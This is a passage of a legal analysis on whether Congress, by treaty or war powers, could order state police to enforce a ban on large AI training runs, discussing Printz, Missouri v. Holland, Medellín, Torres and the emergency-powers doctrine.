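In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled against the government. Justice Black wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation can confer power" on Congress free from the Constitution's restraints. Only three other justices joined his opinion, but courts generally accept the principle.

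Black also had to explain why Holland was still good law. He wrote that the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution, and that where the United States can validly make a treaty, "the Tenth Amendment is no barrier". Both sides of a dispute over clause C could therefore quote Reid. New York would argue that the rule against commandeering is a constitutional restraint, like the right to a jury. Federal lawyers would answer that the rule is the kind of inference about reserved powers that Holmes and Black refused to apply to treaties.

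The Court could have reconsidered Holland in Bond v. United States (2014), because the chemical weapons statute in that case implemented a treaty. Chief Justice Roberts avoided the question by reading the statute narrowly. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts three justices who would have enforced limits on the treaty power and two who would have narrowed Congress's power to implement treaties.

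The two were Scalia and Thomas. Scalia pointed out that the Constitution gives the president a power to "make" treaties. In his view, Congress may pass laws that help make a treaty, such as by paying negotiators, but it needs some other power to pass the domestic laws that the treaty promises. *Missouri v. Holland Lives* (Blackman 2014) quotes the passage in which he dismissed Holmes's contrary sentence as an "ipse dixit", a bare assertion. Golove and Lederman, who had filed a brief in the case, replied on Just Security that Scalia's reading contradicts a unanimous 1901 decision and would endanger many statutes unrelated to treaties.

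Thomas, joined by Scalia and Alito, would have limited treaties to matters with a real connection to foreign relations. He feared that the president and the Senate could otherwise use a treaty to regulate anything. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that there is no consensus on whether such a limit exists.

An AI treaty would probably pass Thomas's test. If China and the United States each agreed to stop large training runs because the other did, the agreement would be about as international as an arms control treaty, even though it restricted work inside one building in Buffalo. Scalia's test would matter more, because under it the treaty would add nothing to clause A, which would still depend on the commerce power, or to clause C.

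Nobody knows whether a majority of the Supreme Court would adopt either view. *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power* (Warshawsky, 2024) found that the Court had cited *Holland* in only five majority opinions and one dissent since the turn of the century, while more than 1,000 law review articles had discussed it.

### The duty to tell arrested foreigners about their consulates

The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations of 1963 already gives local police a duty. The authorities who arrest a foreigner must tell that person without delay about the right to contact their consulate, and in the United States the arresting officers usually work for a city, county or state.

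Virginia's police did not tell Angel Breard, a citizen of Paraguay, about his treaty right to contact his consulate. Virginia executed him in 1998, although the International Court of Justice had ordered a delay and the secretary of state had asked for one. The state's lawyers never argued that requiring police to give this notice was commandeering. Vázquez (1999), in *Breard, Printz, and the Treaty Power*, thought that they could have. Giving the notice takes a minute, but Printz makes no exception for small burdens. If a court struck down the duty, the United States would still owe it to other countries, so federal officials would have to find out about each arrest and give the notice themselves.

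Vázquez also saw a way to uphold the duty. A state can avoid it by not arresting citizens of the countries that joined the treaty. If Congress could forbid those arrests, it could arguably let states make them only if they give the notice, much as the radioactive waste law let states choose between regulating and accepting federal rules. But Vázquez recognized that this would be a "cheap and easy way" around the rule against commandeering. He thought Congress could have saved the Brady Act's order to the sheriffs the same way, with small changes.

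Congress might let state police enter large data centers only if they also looked for illegal training. That threat would be credible only if Congress were willing to keep the police out even after a burglary. It is also unclear whether Congress has the power to keep them out. After Murphy, New York would argue that such a law tells a state how to govern and does not regulate anyone private, while the federal government would argue that it gives data center owners a right to be left alone.

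The consular duty reached the Supreme Court again in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Four years earlier, the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their consular rights. According to the Cato Institute's *Medellin v. Texas*, President George W. Bush then wrote a two-paragraph memorandum directing the Texas courts to carry out the order, something no president had done before. Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row for murder.

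The Court sided with Texas, 6–3. It held that some treaties are only promises between countries and do not become law inside the United States until Congress passes a statute. The president alone cannot make such a treaty domestic law. The justices did not decide whether the Vienna Convention commandeers the police. Bush's memorandum was about state courts, which must apply valid federal law, but there was none for them to apply in this case.

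An AI treaty would probably be a promise of this kind, since countries usually agree to pass their own criminal laws. In that case, SUNY could keep training AI models until Congress enacted clause A. The president could not order state police to help by writing to the governors. The State Department has mostly relied on persuasion to get the consular notices delivered, giving local police training and written guidance.

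### Arguments over a treaty exception to Printz

No court appears to have decided whether the Printz rule applies to a law that carries out a treaty. Legal scholars debated the question soon after Printz.

Flaherty (1999), in *Are We to Be a Nation?*, made the boldest case for an exception, concluding that Congress could still order local police to check gun buyers if it was carrying out a treaty. Flaherty reasoned that the Court had struck down the orders to New York and the sheriffs because Congress lacked the power to give them, not because states are immune from a power Congress does have. Under Holland, a treaty can supply power that Congress otherwise lacks.

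Carter (2001), in *Commandeering Under the Treaty Power*, gave a more practical reason. When Congress can't commandeer a state, it can usually offer money or threaten to displace the state's own laws, and the Court knew this when it decided *Printz*. Carter argued that these methods are less available, or less likely to work, when Congress is carrying out a treaty, so applying the same rule there would protect the states too much. If three states turn down grants for a domestic program, the program can still run in the others, but if three states turn down money to carry out a treaty, the whole country may have broken it.

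Vázquez took a middle position. He saw little reason to exempt treaties from the rule if it covers only the kind of orders the Court struck down in 1992 and 1997, because the federal government has enough other ways to meet its treaty obligations. But he objected to the broader versions some appeals courts had adopted, which would bar Congress from regulating states unless it also regulated private parties. Such a rule would invalidate many treaties, because treaties usually bind only governments.

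Suppose a treaty prohibited governments, but not companies, from building superintelligence, and Congress passed a matching statute. New York would argue that Congress may not single out states, a question that Reno v. Condon left open in 2000. On Vázquez's view, the treaty would be a good reason to reject that argument.

Flaherty's argument seems to skip a step when applied to clause C. A statute that carries out a treaty depends on the Necessary and Proper Clause, and Scalia held in Printz that a law violating state sovereignty is not "proper". He was writing about a commerce law, but he did not suggest that the word means something else when Congress carries out a treaty. A treaty that took effect without a statute and gave orders directly to the police would avoid this difficulty. However, the United States would probably have to ask for such wording itself, because other countries would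 want American training runs to stop and would hardly care whose officers stopped them.

Carter's argument is strongest for the consular notices, because the arresting officer is the first to know about the arrest and is already with the prisoner. It is weaker for large data centers, which federal inspectors can monitor without state help, and would be stronger if the treaty covered much smaller clusters.

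### War powers after Torres

Le Roy Torres was a Texas state trooper and an Army reservist. In Iraq he breathed smoke from pits where the military burned waste, and he came home with a lung disease that, he said, left him unable to do his old job. Texas refused to give him a different one. A federal statute lets returning service members sue employers, including states, for refusing this kind of accommodation, but Texas claimed sovereign immunity.

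In *Torres v. Texas Department of Public Safety* (2022), Justice Breyer wrote for five justices of the Supreme Court that the states had given up this immunity when they joined the Union. He reasoned that Congress's power to raise and support armed forces is "complete in itself", so a state's consent can never be a condition of using it. The Constitution spells out the war powers in several provisions and forbids states to keep troops in peacetime without Congress's permission. The framers also remembered the Revolutionary War, which the country nearly lost because Congress had to ask the states for soldiers.

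Defenders of clause C could build on this by arguing that if states may not obstruct the raising of an army, perhaps they may not refuse to help with it either. Breyer wrote that in this field Congress may legislate "at the expense of traditional state sovereignty". Justice Thomas, borrowing a phrase from Alden v. Maine, objected in dissent that letting people sue a state in its own courts commandeers the state's political machinery, but the majority allowed the suit.

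But the majority never mentioned Printz, and the case was a poor test of it. Texas had the same duty as any private employer, and under Garcia, Congress could have imposed that duty through its commerce power. The only dispute was over who could sue. Agreeing not to get in the way of an army is also different from agreeing to take orders from Congress. Thomas read the decision as covering only the two clauses on the Army and the Navy.

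A training ban does not obviously fall under either clause, because it would stop people from building something rather than equip or recruit anyone. A law that let the Defense Department use CalCompute to train military models would come closer. So even if Torres applies to commandeering, which no court seems to have decided, it might not support clause C.

Torres may help the treaty argument more, because it gives supporters of an exception a point that Flaherty and Carter did not have. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, so a court could call the federal treaty power complete in itself. Thomas's dissent contains some evidence against this. Congress refused to make an exception for treaty cases when it wrote the Eleventh Amendment in the 1790s to protect states from lawsuits.

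### State officials in past drafts

The military draft is the best historical test of whether the federal government can command state officers in wartime. In 1863, during the Civil War, Congress set up a national draft run by federal provost marshals. In 1917 it relied on the states instead. The 1917 statute authorized President Wilson to "utilize the service" of state officers and made it a crime to disobey his directions under the Act, which sounds like commandeering.

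Scalia considered this statute in Printz and was not persuaded. He thought "utilize" might mean only that the president could use officers whose states had offered them. On this reading, the criminal penalty applied only to directions the president was entitled to give. In his regulations, Wilson only "requested" the governors' help, and the governors all agreed and gave the orders to their own subordinates.

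This is reasonable evidence of how Wilson behaved, but weaker evidence of what Congress could have done. Because no governor refused, no court had to decide whether one could. Wilson's proclamation also "called upon" state officers to perform certain duties, and a wartime governor might have taken that as more than a request. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918 and rejected the objection that it would absorb the state militias, but that decision concerned the men the government drafted, not the officials who registered them.

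Later statutes fit Scalia's account better. The current military draft law authorizes the president to use federal officers but only to "accept" the services of state officers. An AI statute could use the same word without raising any constitutional question.

### Whether a catastrophe would justify an exception

Suppose federal experts believe that a company in Buffalo is six hours from finishing a model that nobody could control, and only the city police can get there in time. Justice Stevens raised the same worry in his Printz dissent, but the stakes here are higher than any he described. The rule against commandeering exists to preserve the states, and it would be strange to apply it in a way that might destroy them. A narrow exception could end as soon as federal agents arrived.

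Supporters of a ban could quote language from older cases. Holmes wrote in Holland that there may be matters of "the sharpest exigency" that only a treaty and a statute together could deal with. In wartime cases, the Court has repeated that the power to wage war is the power to wage it successfully.

Still, the Court has refused to weigh such needs in its commandeering cases. In the radioactive waste case, Justice O'Connor wrote that the Constitution divides power so that nobody can concentrate it "as an expedient solution to the crisis of the day". Chief Justice Hughes had made the general point in Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell (1934), a case about mortgages in the Depression, where he wrote that "Emergency does not create power." He added that an emergency may be an occasion to use a power the government already has, but Printz holds that Congress does not have the power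 to commandeer state officials.

An exception would also be hard to limit. AI researchers disagree about which training runs are dangerous, so judges would have to choose between experts, probably with very little time. If judges deferred to the federal government, it could declare an emergency whenever it was short of inspectors.

No court has decided whether Congress may command state police in a true emergency. A lower court that followed Printz would hold that it may not. But doctrine alone may not reliably predict the ruling, because judges have sometimes deferred to the government when they thought the country was in danger. The most notorious example is Korematsu v. United States (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast.

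In practice, a court would probably not rule within six hours. The governor of New York would have strong reason to send troopers voluntarily, since New Yorkers would be in danger too. Printz would matter mainly afterward, if the federal government tried to punish an officer who had refused to go.

The Constitution does provide one way to take control of state personnel in a crisis. Congress may provide for calling up the militia, which today means the National Guard, to enforce federal law, put down insurrections and repel invasions. Guard members then serve under the president at federal expense. Governors cannot always prevent this. After California and Maine refused to let their troops train in Honduras in the 1980s, Congress limited governors' power to block such training, and the Court unanimously upheld the limit in Perpich v. Department of Defense (1990).

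This power covers the Guard but not sheriffs or city police, and because the Constitution spells it out, an unwritten power to command those officers is harder to infer. The president also needs a statute that fits the situation. In December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking President Trump from deploying Guard troops around Chicago, because the government had not shown that any law allowed the military to enforce the law there. If Congress wanted soldiers to be able to close a data center on short notice, it would be wise to authorize that in the ban.
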